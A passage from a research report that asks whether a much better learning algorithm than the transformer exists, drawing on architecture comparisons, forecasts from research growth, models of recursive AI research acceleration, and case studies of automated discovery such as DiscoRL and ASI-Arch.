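The xLSTM is a modern version of the LSTM from the group of Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* is one of the most thorough comparisons with the transformer, covering models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. For the same training compute, the xLSTM reached a somewhat lower error than a standard dense transformer, and its advantage grew with the length of the text. However, the xLSTM's developers ran the comparison themselves, and a dense transformer is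 easier to beat than one with expert layers.

*Kimi Linear* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, compared a hybrid with a stronger baseline. The hybrid has three layers with a fixed-size memory for each layer of full attention. Moonshot trained it and a full-attention model with the same recipe, both with expert layers, and found a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16. The hybrid's main benefit is that, once trained, it can generate text up to six times as fast when the input is a million tokens long. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, released a hybrid in early 2025 but returned to full attention for its M2 model later that year. It explained that the hybrid's weakness in reasoning over several steps had become clear only at larger scale.

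The Dragon Hatchling, from the company Pathway, is the most deliberately brain-like of the group. It represents a model as a large network of simple neurons that interact locally, with few active at a time. Its short-term memory follows a Hebbian rule, in which a connection gets stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Pathway reported in 2025 that, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, it performs about as well as transformers of GPT-2's design with the same size and training data. GPT-2's design is a weak baseline, because Patel and Han found that GPT-2's recipe needs 3.7 times as much compute as one from 2025. Gradient descent still sets the long-term weights, so the Dragon Hatchling doesn't test a brain-like rule for lasting learning.

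None of these designs has shown a training gain near the factor of 29 that Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer over the LSTM in tiny networks. A gain that grows with scale could start small, but the comparisons by Waleffe and colleagues and by Hochreiter went up to 7 or 8 billion parameters, hundreds of times the size at which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is already obvious. If one of these designs had an advantage that grew as quickly, it should have been visible at that size.

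### Why they come out so nearly equal

One possible reason is that the limit comes from the data. Some theories of scaling assume that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and facts, some needed constantly and most rarely. A network learns the common ones first. With each tenfold increase in compute, it learns items that are rarer by a roughly constant factor, and how much this reduces the error depends on how often those items occur in text. A better layer could reduce the compute needed to learn each item without changing the slope of the curve.

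Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies that found little difference in slope between architectures, which fits this theory. Their own LSTM result doesn't fit a strict version of it, because the LSTM and the transformer learned from the same text but had clearly different slopes. Perhaps the data become the limit only once an architecture is good enough, and LSTMs aren't good enough because their memories are small. Even for architectures that are good enough, the limit applies only to ordinary training on a given dataset. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed that choosing the most informative examples could, in principle, make error fall much faster than under the usual scaling laws.

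The shared limit could also come from the approach itself, since all these networks learn by gradient descent to predict the next token. The comparisons between architectures can't confirm this, because none of them includes a system that learns in a very different way.

A third explanation is that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the essential methods by the late 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after 2012, when people began to train them on GPUs made for video games. Hooker worries that chips are now so specialized for multiplying large matrices that an idea that needs other operations may look like a failure.

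The transformer suited GPUs from the beginning because it processes all positions in parallel. Chip makers have since designed their products around it, and thousands of engineers have tuned its settings. The alternatives that come close to it are those that researchers adapted to GPUs. Gu and Dao wrote special code to keep Mamba's summary in a GPU's fastest memory, and the main version of the xLSTM drops the connections that forced the original LSTM to process one token at a time. Any idea that nobody could adapt in this way is missing from the comparisons.

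However, poor hardware fit can't easily hide an algorithm's advantage from researchers who count operations. Suppose a new algorithm needs a hundredth of the transformer's operations, but each one takes a hundred times as long on a GPU. It would take as long to train as the transformer and look useless to a company, but counting the operations in a small experiment would reveal the gain. So the hardware lottery better explains why researchers never scaled up some ideas than why the ideas they did scale up perform alike. Poor tuning is harder to rule out as an explanation, because an untuned algorithm also needs more operations.

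Among networks that learn from text by gradient descent, replacements for attention perform about as well as attention, and the most likely reason seems to be that the data and the shared training method limit them all. Another replacement is therefore an unpromising place to look for a hundredfold or thousandfold gain. A search would have a better chance if it changed how the network learns its weights or how the system chooses what to learn from, and it would have to include algorithms that run inefficiently on GPUs. An automated researcher could test slow programs in small experiments, but it would still have to choose which ones to test at a scale where a growing advantage becomes visible. Those larger experiments would be the hardest to run for an algorithm that is a hundred times slower on a GPU.

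## What growth in publications and research effort says about the next discovery

Far more people work on AI today than when the transformer appeared in 2017. If discoveries depend on effort, the next one as important as the transformer should take less than the nine years since then. But much of the effort may be going into other questions, and the effort needed to find big ideas may be growing as fast as the field.

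### How fast the field is growing

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, the latest year with data. Growth averaged 8.8% a year, enough to double annual output in a little over eight years. It slowed to 6.3% in 2024. About 62,500 of the 2024 papers appeared in repositories such as arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review or without it.

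The leading conferences have grown faster. Submissions to the main program of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference had 1,354 attendees in 2010, according to its 2025 fact sheet, and 26,380 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, though the 2025 total may include online attendees. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post by the user root, gives an unofficial figure of 19,797 submissions for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a similar conference.

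Research inputs at the leading companies have grown even faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that their staff grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### What paper counts miss

Few of these papers look for a new learning algorithm. Stanford HAI's classifier assigns about 118,000 of the 2024 papers to computer vision and 34,000 to generative AI (a paper can have several topics). A study that uses a standard network to spot crop disease adds one paper to the count, just as "Attention Is All You Need" did in 2017.

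The counts also leave out a growing amount of important work inside companies. Industry produced 87 of the 95 AI models that Epoch AI listed as notable in 2025, and universities produced one. But universities wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024, while companies wrote only 11.5%. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 and six of the 100 most-cited of 2024. Companies may simply have written fewer papers that became highly cited, but they have also become more secretive in other ways. Developers didn't release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. If a company kept a better algorithm secret, other researchers would have to discover it independently.

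Other problems make the growth look larger than it is. NeurIPS accepted only about a quarter of the papers it received in 2025. Authors usually send a rejected paper to the next conference, so the same paper can appear in the totals for both NeurIPS and ICLR. LLMs have also made papers easier to write. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that, by September 2024, LLMs had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science abstracts. Most of this was probably help with wording, which doesn't make the research less valuable. But in October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that hadn't passed peer review elsewhere, because it was receiving too many and LLMs had made them quick to produce.

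So paper counts may overstate the growth of public research and understate the growth of private research. Neither growth rate measures how many people are looking for an algorithm very different from the transformer.

### Waiting for another transformer

Scott Alexander made a rough forecast in May 2026 without using any of these figures. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he applied Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. If the last discovery of a given size was *T* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

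$$P = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between two discoveries. The transformer is nine years old, so if its successor arrives within three years, the gap is at most 12 years long and today falls in its last quarter. A random moment has a 25% chance of falling there, so the chance of a successor within three years is 25%. Within nine years, it is 50%. Alexander compares the three-year figure with forecasts by people who expect LLMs alone to reach general intelligence, and finds that a new paradigm could arrive about as soon as LLMs reach that point.

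A forecast from a single past date is very uncertain. The same formula gives a 5% chance that the next discovery arrives within six months and a 5% chance that it takes more than 171 years. The formula applies only if another discovery of this size exists, so someone who gives that a 70% chance should lower the three-year figure from 25% to about 18%.

The result also depends on which past discovery is used as the starting point. The table applies the formula to most of Alexander's landmarks. The last column shows the result if research effort doubles every three years, a calculation explained below.

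| Last discovery of the same size | Years ago | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, with growing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| Training on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 2.0 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 2.7 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 2.9 years |
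| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 3.0 years |

The top two rows are improvements within the paradigm, so they are weak evidence about when something will replace the transformer. If the discovery is a new architecture trained by gradient descent, the transformer is a fair comparison. Byrnes expects a branch that splits off before modern deep learning, so one of the last two rows is more appropriate. Those rows give a 50% chance after 16 or 59 years. If the discovery has to match the brain's advantage over LLMs in data efficiency, there may be no comparable event in the history of AI, in which case the formula can't be used.

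People also choose landmarks with hindsight. In 2017 the transformer was a better system for translation, and few researchers could have known that its advantage would grow so much with scale. Someone may therefore have already made an equally important discovery that nobody has recognized. But a list made today will include some recent changes that people would leave out in 20 years, which makes discoveries seem more frequent than they are.

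### Counting effort instead of years

If discoveries depend on the amount of research, the formula should measure time in research effort instead of calendar years. Suppose yearly effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so. The past nine years then contain only 3.8 years of work at today's level, because the field was smaller for most of that time. The growing field would do the same amount of work again in the next 2.7 years, so the median wait falls from nine years to 2.7.

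In general, if effort doubles every *d* years, the median wait is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(2 - 2^{-T/d}\right)$$

Here are the results for the measures of growth above, with *T* = 9:

| Measure of effort | Doubling time | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | | 9 years |
| AI publications, 2013–2024 | 8.2 years | 5.1 years |
| NeurIPS submissions, 2020–2025 | 4.2 years | 3.5 years |
| NeurIPS attendance, 2010–2025 | 3.5 years | 3.1 years |
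| Assumed growth | 3 years | 2.7 years |

The last column of the earlier table shows a problem with this calculation. If effort doubles every three years, the expected wait for the next discovery as large as the transformer is about the same as for the next one as large as the multi-layer perceptron. This is because the next three years will contain as much research as all of history, so the median wait can never exceed three years, however rare the discovery was. If that result is absurd, an hour of research today must produce less progress towards a major discovery than an hour did in 1967.

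If discoveries get harder as fast as effort grows, the median wait is nine years again. If difficulty grows half as fast, so that useful effort doubles every six years, the median wait is 4.3 years. Alexander thinks a field's growth usually cancels out the growing difficulty, which is why he counts in years. But the number of AI researchers has grown at a rate he calls unprecedented for a scientific field, so he treats nine years as an upper bound. This assumes that difficulty in AI has grown at a more ordinary rate, for which he gives no evidence.

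### Whether more research brings more discoveries

Computer chips are a well-documented case in which growth in research effort was cancelled out by the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, yet each doubling still took about two years. They also found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

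They measured steady improvement, though, and a new paradigm may avoid the accumulated difficulty. An engineer in 1945 who wanted better vacuum tubes faced diminishing returns that didn't apply to the transistor. The easy improvements to transformers may be running out, while none of the easy improvements to a different algorithm have been made yet. That is a reason to search for one, but it doesn't help predict how long the search will take.

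Johan Chu and James Evans studied citations among 90 million papers and suggested in 2021 that new ideas can have a harder time spreading in a large field. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans think that researchers who can't keep up with the literature fall back on the papers everyone already knows, so new work is less likely to displace old work. AI now publishes well over 100,000 papers a year, and its best-known paper is the one that introduced the transformer. But AI had already passed 100,000 papers a year in 2017, and the transformer still took over language research within about three years. Benchmarks probably make a clearly better idea easier to notice.

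Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk concluded in a 2023 *Nature* study that papers have become less disruptive since 1945. They scored each paper using the later papers that cite it or its sources. A later paper counts as +1 if it cites only the original paper, −1 if it cites both the paper and its sources, and 0 if it cites only the sources. The score is the average of these values, so a paper that makes its predecessors irrelevant scores near 1. Across 45 million papers, the yearly average fell by more than 90%, although the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same.

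Critics found that a paper automatically scores 1 if the database lists none of its references, because no later paper can be counted as citing them. Such papers are more common in old records. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that they account for most of the decline, while Park, Leahey and Funk maintain that a decline remains after adjustment. The constant number of highly disruptive papers would matter most here, since it would again mean that growth in research has produced no extra discoveries. But missing references affect that count as well, so it is weak evidence.

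Together, these studies make the 2.7-year figure hard to believe. They don't establish nine years either, because none of them measures the time between new learning algorithms. For a discovery as large as the transformer, a median between about four and nine years seems reasonable, assuming the discovery exists and people are looking for it.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the size of the field, arguing that somebody would already have found a far better algorithm if one existed. Byrnes correctly replies that a simple idea can be very hard to find, but that doesn't settle how much the failure so far should count as evidence against such an algorithm.

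How much the failure to find a better algorithm should lower our confidence that one exists depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone was 70% confident that the algorithm exists and thinks past research had a 50% chance of finding it if it did. The failure should lower their confidence to 54%. If past research had only a 5% chance, they should still be 69% confident. Researchers have searched thoroughly for replacements for attention in networks trained on text, so their failure to find a large gain is real evidence against one. They have searched much less thoroughly for algorithms that learn in a very different way, such as the kind Byrnes has in mind, because most of the recent growth in research has gone into LLMs. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against those algorithms.

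More hopefully, the discovery may already be in the literature, unnoticed. This has happened often with neural networks. Researchers described the method behind backpropagation in 1970, but it became popular only after 1986. The rectified linear unit, a simple activation function, dates from the 1960s but became standard around 2011. The LSTM used a direct path to carry information across many time steps in 1997, and the corresponding shortcut between layers became common in 2015. If the next breakthrough has been overlooked in the same way, an AI system that reads papers and runs competent experiments might find it without being especially original.

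By a rough calculation, such a search is feasible. If publications grew steadily between 2013 and 2024, about two million appeared in those years. Testing one idea from each at 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the scale of Patel and Han's experiments, would take 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about as many as GPT-4's training. Most of the papers don't propose a learning algorithm, so the real list of ideas to test would be much shorter.

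However, people remember the forgotten ideas that eventually worked, and nobody has counted the far larger number that were rightly forgotten. Many ideas also work well only in combination, as the transformer's parts did, and two million ideas make two trillion pairs. Testing every pair would take a million times as much compute as testing each idea alone, so an automated system would need good judgment about which pairs to try.

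Alexander largely assumes that such ideas exist. He expects that if scaling stops working, the leading companies will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and one will succeed. The time since the last discovery would then be nearly irrelevant, because the delay would be due to a lack of interest. But the best-known alternatives to attention have already had serious trials, so the companies would have to find their solution among the less familiar proposals, which are also the least tested.

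### Adding automated researchers

AI systems could increase research effort much faster than universities can train people. In a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic said that using Claude roughly quadrupled their output. If AI quadrupled all research effort from now on, the median wait of 2.7 years would fall to about ten months.

That assumes research consists entirely of the work that AI speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, with most of the rest going to compute. On standard economic assumptions, four times as much labour gives only about 1.6 times as much research (the cube root of 4), which shortens the wait from 2.7 years to 1.9. They also think the fourfold figure is probably too high. The extra effort speeds up this discovery only if companies direct it at algorithms very different from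 the transformer.

Over time, automated research could have a larger effect by improving the AI systems that do it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a number *r*, the returns to research. It measures how many times AI software doubles in efficiency or ability when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and *r* is 3. Each doubling of the software then takes 26% more total effort, because 1.26 cubed is 2. The next doubling needs 1.26 times as much work as the last, but the AI researchers are now twice as productive, so it takes only 63% as long. In general, each doubling takes

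$$2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer, and progress slows down, although a first doubling in one month would still lead to more than five doublings in the first year.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
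| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8–2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic problem) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| GPUs | about 5 |

The figure for GPUs and the findings of Bloom and colleagues can both be right. In their data, each researcher contributed a smaller percentage improvement than before, but chip density still grew about 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, which gives an *r* of 5. That value would have been enough for acceleration if better chips could have designed better chips without help.

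For AI software, Eth and Davidson estimate *r* at between 1 and 4, counting improvements in models' capabilities as well as their efficiency. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if compute stays fixed. This lower range includes both acceleration and a slowdown, so they conclude only that acceleration is plausible.

### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues assess the current strength of the loop by multiplying three effects: better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more research produces better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more human labour or compute.

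On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. The return to research can be estimated by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Progress therefore accelerates if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research output by at least 15% for progress to accelerate.

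Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. Even if Claude made researchers four times as productive over that period, the gain per point was only about 9%, and the product of the three effects was 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI isn't yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but they think the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

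This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho now guesses, the return to research is 2.1 and the product is about 1.2, above the threshold. Byrnes guesses that changes to the learning algorithm alone yield improvement of about 30% a year, which would make the return 0.24 and the product 0.13. Both calculations keep the other numbers the same, although nobody knows how fast effort on learning algorithms has grown. So AI may soon accelerate improvements in data, training tasks and code without much effect on the search for a new algorithm.

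Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for this. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less with architectures, where a check can take many. Fast progress on one part can also stop mattering. Suppose two steps of a training run each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one step by a factor of a thousand and leaves the other alone, the whole run still needs just over half as much compute as before. Progress comes in a short burst that ends when the unimproved step accounts for most of the compute.

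However, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that narrow progress could become broad if an AI system that is good only at optimizing benchmarks came across a highly sample-efficient algorithm that can update its weights while in use. That is close to the discovery this report is about, and if it happened, past rates of progress would no longer be a guide to future progress.

### How much experiments limit automated research

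AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the "elasticity of substitution". If labour and compute matter equally at the start, and labour then grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same, research output grows about 266-fold at an elasticity of 2 and 32-fold at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, output at most doubles, however many researchers the company adds.

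Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies spent on staff and compute. In one version of their analysis, staff and compute could easily replace each other. In another, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and found that staff and compute could hardly replace each other at all. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, but the difference between the two versions still shows that the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be.

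The limit is tighter when the gains from a new algorithm grow with scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With both at 100, capability is 10,000. A discovery that raises algorithm quality to 1,000 then adds nothing until the developer buys more compute. Eth and Davidson raise a related concern about the historical estimates of *r*. Researchers may have found new algorithms so steadily because growing compute kept letting them search at scales nobody had tried. If so, they would run out of easy discoveries sooner with a fixed number of chips.

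Eth and Davidson also describe several ways around the limit. More efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs. Automated researchers could check their code for bugs before running it, stop an experiment as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from each one. They could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. But such predictions work best within a known paradigm, because a new algorithm has no scaling curve until somebody has trained it at several sizes.

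### If the algorithm is cheap to test

The compute limit matters much less if a small experiment can reveal the new algorithm's advantage. For illustration, suppose a company sets aside 10<sup>27</sup> operations for experiments. It could run 100 experiments with 10<sup>25</sup> operations each, and would have to choose them carefully. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations each, it could run 100 million, more than human researchers could design or interpret. Automated researchers would be valuable then, because ideas and careful analysis would be scarce.

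Small tests also save time, which extra chips often can't do. A researcher who needs each result before planning the next test can run six two-month tests in a year, or more than 8,000 one-hour tests. In July 2026 Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued that limits on working in parallel could delay very rapid technological progress even after AI automates research. Such limits matter less when each step is short.

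Testing the algorithm may take little compute, because the brain's clearest advantage over LLMs is how little data it needs, and researchers can measure data efficiency with small models. An algorithm that learned a language from a thousandth of the usual text would stand out in a test that used far less compute than a frontier training run. If Byrnes is right that training human-level AI takes only 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the company above could train the full version 50,000 times.

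But a small test might miss the algorithm, because its advantage could appear only at large scale or after the equivalent of years of experience. A mouse's brain has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a human's and may run much the same learning algorithm, yet nobody who studied only mice would have predicted that a larger brain could learn algebra. An automated researcher that built the equivalent of a mouse would need a good reason to spend a thousand times more on the next version, and most standard AI benchmarks wouldn't provide one.

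The small amount of compute needed for a test also strengthens the case that the algorithm doesn't exist. One modern data-center GPU can do 10<sup>19</sup> operations in about seven hours, so thousands of university groups could have run the decisive experiment at any time in the last few years. If the algorithm exists and takes that little compute to test, something other than compute must have kept people from finding it. Perhaps the idea is very hard to think of, or several details have to be right at once before it works at all. Automated researchers could help a great deal with getting the details right, because they can try many combinations without giving up, but it's less clear that they can help with thinking of the idea.

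## What AI systems have discovered about AI so far

Automated research has produced better attention layers, training settings and data filters, as well as one complete rule for reinforcement learning. Nearly all of these change details of existing methods. The reinforcement learning rule departs furthest from what people had designed, and it came from a search that didn't involve an LLM.

### Searching a space and choosing one

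Automated search for better AI is older than LLMs. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had one network propose designs for another, a method known as neural architecture search. People write a list of building blocks, and a program looks for the best way to connect them. It may find a combination that nobody has tried, but only of blocks on the list.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, searched for learning programs starting from empty ones, using only basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. The search repeatedly copied one of the better programs, changed the copy at random and tested it on small image-classification tasks. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks that learn by gradient descent, along with several later refinements. This shows that a search can find gradient descent starting from almost nothing, but the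 test problems were tiny and most of what it found was already known.

The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed a more ambitious project in 2019. His "AI-generating algorithms" would automatically design networks, their learning rules and the tasks they train on. He cites evolution as a precedent because it produced human intelligence.

In open research, the system also chooses what to work on. *The Station* (2025) compares most LLM-based systems to a "rigid factory pipeline", in which a central program picks a baseline, asks an LLM for one improvement and tests the result against a fixed metric. The Station instead gives its agents a shared, lasting environment where they can keep notes, read and publish papers, talk to each other and submit experiments.

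A search can't find an algorithm outside its search space. But a larger space also contains more useless programs, so a system with more freedom won't necessarily find anything newer. One way to grade a result is by what it would change in a textbook: a number, a component, the rule by which networks learn, or the whole approach.

### A learning rule found by machine

People usually write the formula that a reinforcement learning agent uses to update its weights. Most of these formulas also specify what the agent should predict, such as its future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a program could find alternatives even to these basic ideas. A larger project at Google DeepMind, published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), found a rule called DiscoRL.

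DiscoRL's agents choose actions and also output extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards and defines the loss that the agent should reduce. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the rule is useless. Many agents then learn by this rule, each in its own environment. The program estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved the agents' performance, and makes that change. In simplified form, the two updates are

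$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_\eta J(\theta')$$

where θ stands for the agent's weights, η for the meta-network's weights, *L* for the loss that the meta-network defines, and *J* for the agent's performance after it has learned. The first update is ordinary learning, and the second improves the way the agent learns.

The first version of the rule, Disco57, came from a search that used 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues then used it without changes to train agents on two other collections of games. They added those collections to the search to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, including the notoriously complicated NetHack. They report that DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best human-designed rules on several benchmarks, and that it also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more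 data than those in the search. The extra predictions anticipated events such as large rewards. Oh and colleagues released the code and the weights of Disco103, so other researchers can check the rule.

DiscoRL makes it hard to maintain Byrnes's claim that automatic search has only ever chosen a few settings. The weights of its meta-network hold far more than the 100 bits he allows for such searches, and the rule they define works at a useful scale. On the textbook scale, DiscoRL changes the learning rule, at least for reinforcement learning.

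In the search that found DiscoRL, people still decided that an agent would make predictions, that a loss would train it by gradient descent, and that each game would supply a score. The search therefore couldn't find a way of learning that uses no loss. It also moves by small steps that must each look like an improvement, so it can miss a better rule that requires several changes at once. DiscoRL doesn't compete with the transformer, because a transformer could learn by it. The rule is also a trained network, much longer than the formulas it beats, so it doesn't support the idea that the best learning algorithm is short.

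### 1,773 variations on linear attention

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, a system in which LLMs design new attention layers. Its starting point is DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Linear attention stores what it has read in a matrix *S* of fixed size. DeltaNet updates the matrix by

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

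where *k* is a key, *v* is the value to store under it, and β controls how strongly to write. Suppose the matrix holds the value 5 under "price" and the text now gives 7. Simple linear attention would add 7 to the 5 already there and later return 12. DeltaNet looks up the 5, finds that it is 2 too low and adds only the difference.

In each round, an LLM receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50 and a few notes from a collection that summarizes about 100 research papers. It then writes the code for a new design and explains the reason for it. Other LLM calls check whether the idea is new and repair code that crashes. After training, another LLM analyses the result for use in later rounds. The main search used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Each design's score is the average of its improvement in training loss, its improvement on benchmarks, and an LLM's rating of its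 novelty, efficiency and elegance.

The system tested 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet on both the measured and the rated parts of the score. About 150 went on to a test at 340 million parameters, and 105 passed. Xu and colleagues then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on the eight benchmarks that guided the search and on six new ones.

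| Design | Benchmarks used in the search | New benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human successor) | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 (human competitor) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best AI design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five AI designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

The best design beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. But the design's lead is 1.52 points on the benchmarks that guided the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. The average gain of the five designs also fell, from 0.77 points to 0.29. Some overfitting therefore seems likely, though Xu and colleagues see the gains on new benchmarks as proof that the search didn't overfit.

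Chance could explain part of the rest. Scores on one of the 14 benchmarks move in steps of 0.83 points, which suggests it has only 120 questions. With so few questions, chance can easily shift a score by four or five points, which moves the overall average by about 0.3. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored below it here, mostly because of a low score on a single benchmark.

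Prediction error is a steadier measure. The best design lowered perplexity (the exponential of the prediction error) on Wikipedia text from DeltaNet's 17.00 to 15.77. DeltaNet might need 1.5 to 2 times as much compute to match that, according to the Chinchilla formula. That is a respectable gain, but the five AI designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could train on 48% more text than the slowest of them in the same time. The comparison also leaves out ordinary attention, so it doesn't show that any of these designs beats a transformer.

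The critique *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture* calls the system's engineering real but objects to the claims made for it. An early version of the paper about the system was titled "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery" and presented the system as superintelligence for AI research. According to the critique, an LLM judge may give high scores for a persuasive description rather than a good design, and the winning designs look like known parts added together, unlike AlphaGo's famously surprising move in Go. The judge's scale supports the objection about scoring, because Xu and colleagues set it so that DeltaNet deserved 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet 10, although Gated DeltaNet did worse than DeltaNet in their own large test.

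The early version also claimed a scaling law for discovery, because the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments. According to the critique, one straight line isn't enough to establish a law. The same line would be expected if every attempt had an equal chance of passing a fixed threshold. It shows that the system hadn't run out of slightly better designs, but not whether more experiments lead to a bigger discovery.

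An LLM sorted the designs' ideas by origin, tracing 52% to the human papers and 38% to the system's earlier experiments, and classing the other 10% as original. In the 105 successful designs, 6.6% of the ideas were original. These designs mostly added gates and convolutions that let the network choose between several paths for each token, which counts as changing one component on the textbook scale.

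The search was reproducible in a limited sense. Two shorter reruns with a different LLM improved at almost the same rate as the original. Design rules from the DeltaNet search also raised the scores of three other architectures at 340 million parameters, by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. The same group ran all of these tests.

### A filter that would have rejected the transformer

ASI-Arch discards any design whose training loss falls more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because a very low loss usually means that a programming mistake gives the network access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. But by the Chinchilla formula, a 10% drop for networks of this size corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of only about 3. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of at least 7.9 for the transformer over the LSTM in networks of similar size. ASI-Arch would probably have discarded a design that improved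 on DeltaNet by that much.

ASI-Arch also stops any run that trains less than half as fast as DeltaNet. This saves GPU time, but it excludes algorithms that run inefficiently on existing chips, and an overlooked discovery is most likely to be among those. Both rules are sensible for finding a better linear attention layer, but they make the absence of a breakthrough among 1,773 designs very weak evidence that none was possible.

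The first problem would be easy to fix. At a later stage, Xu and colleagues change the later tokens of a text and check that the network's processing of earlier tokens stays the same. Running this test on every suspiciously good design would identify the ones that leak information from later tokens, without discarding genuine discoveries.

The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours. Its training runs used roughly 10<sup>21</sup> operations by the 6*ND* rule, nearly 20,000 times fewer than GPT-4's training. A leading company could run a search with much larger models or a much broader space.

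### Reward formulas and cleaner data

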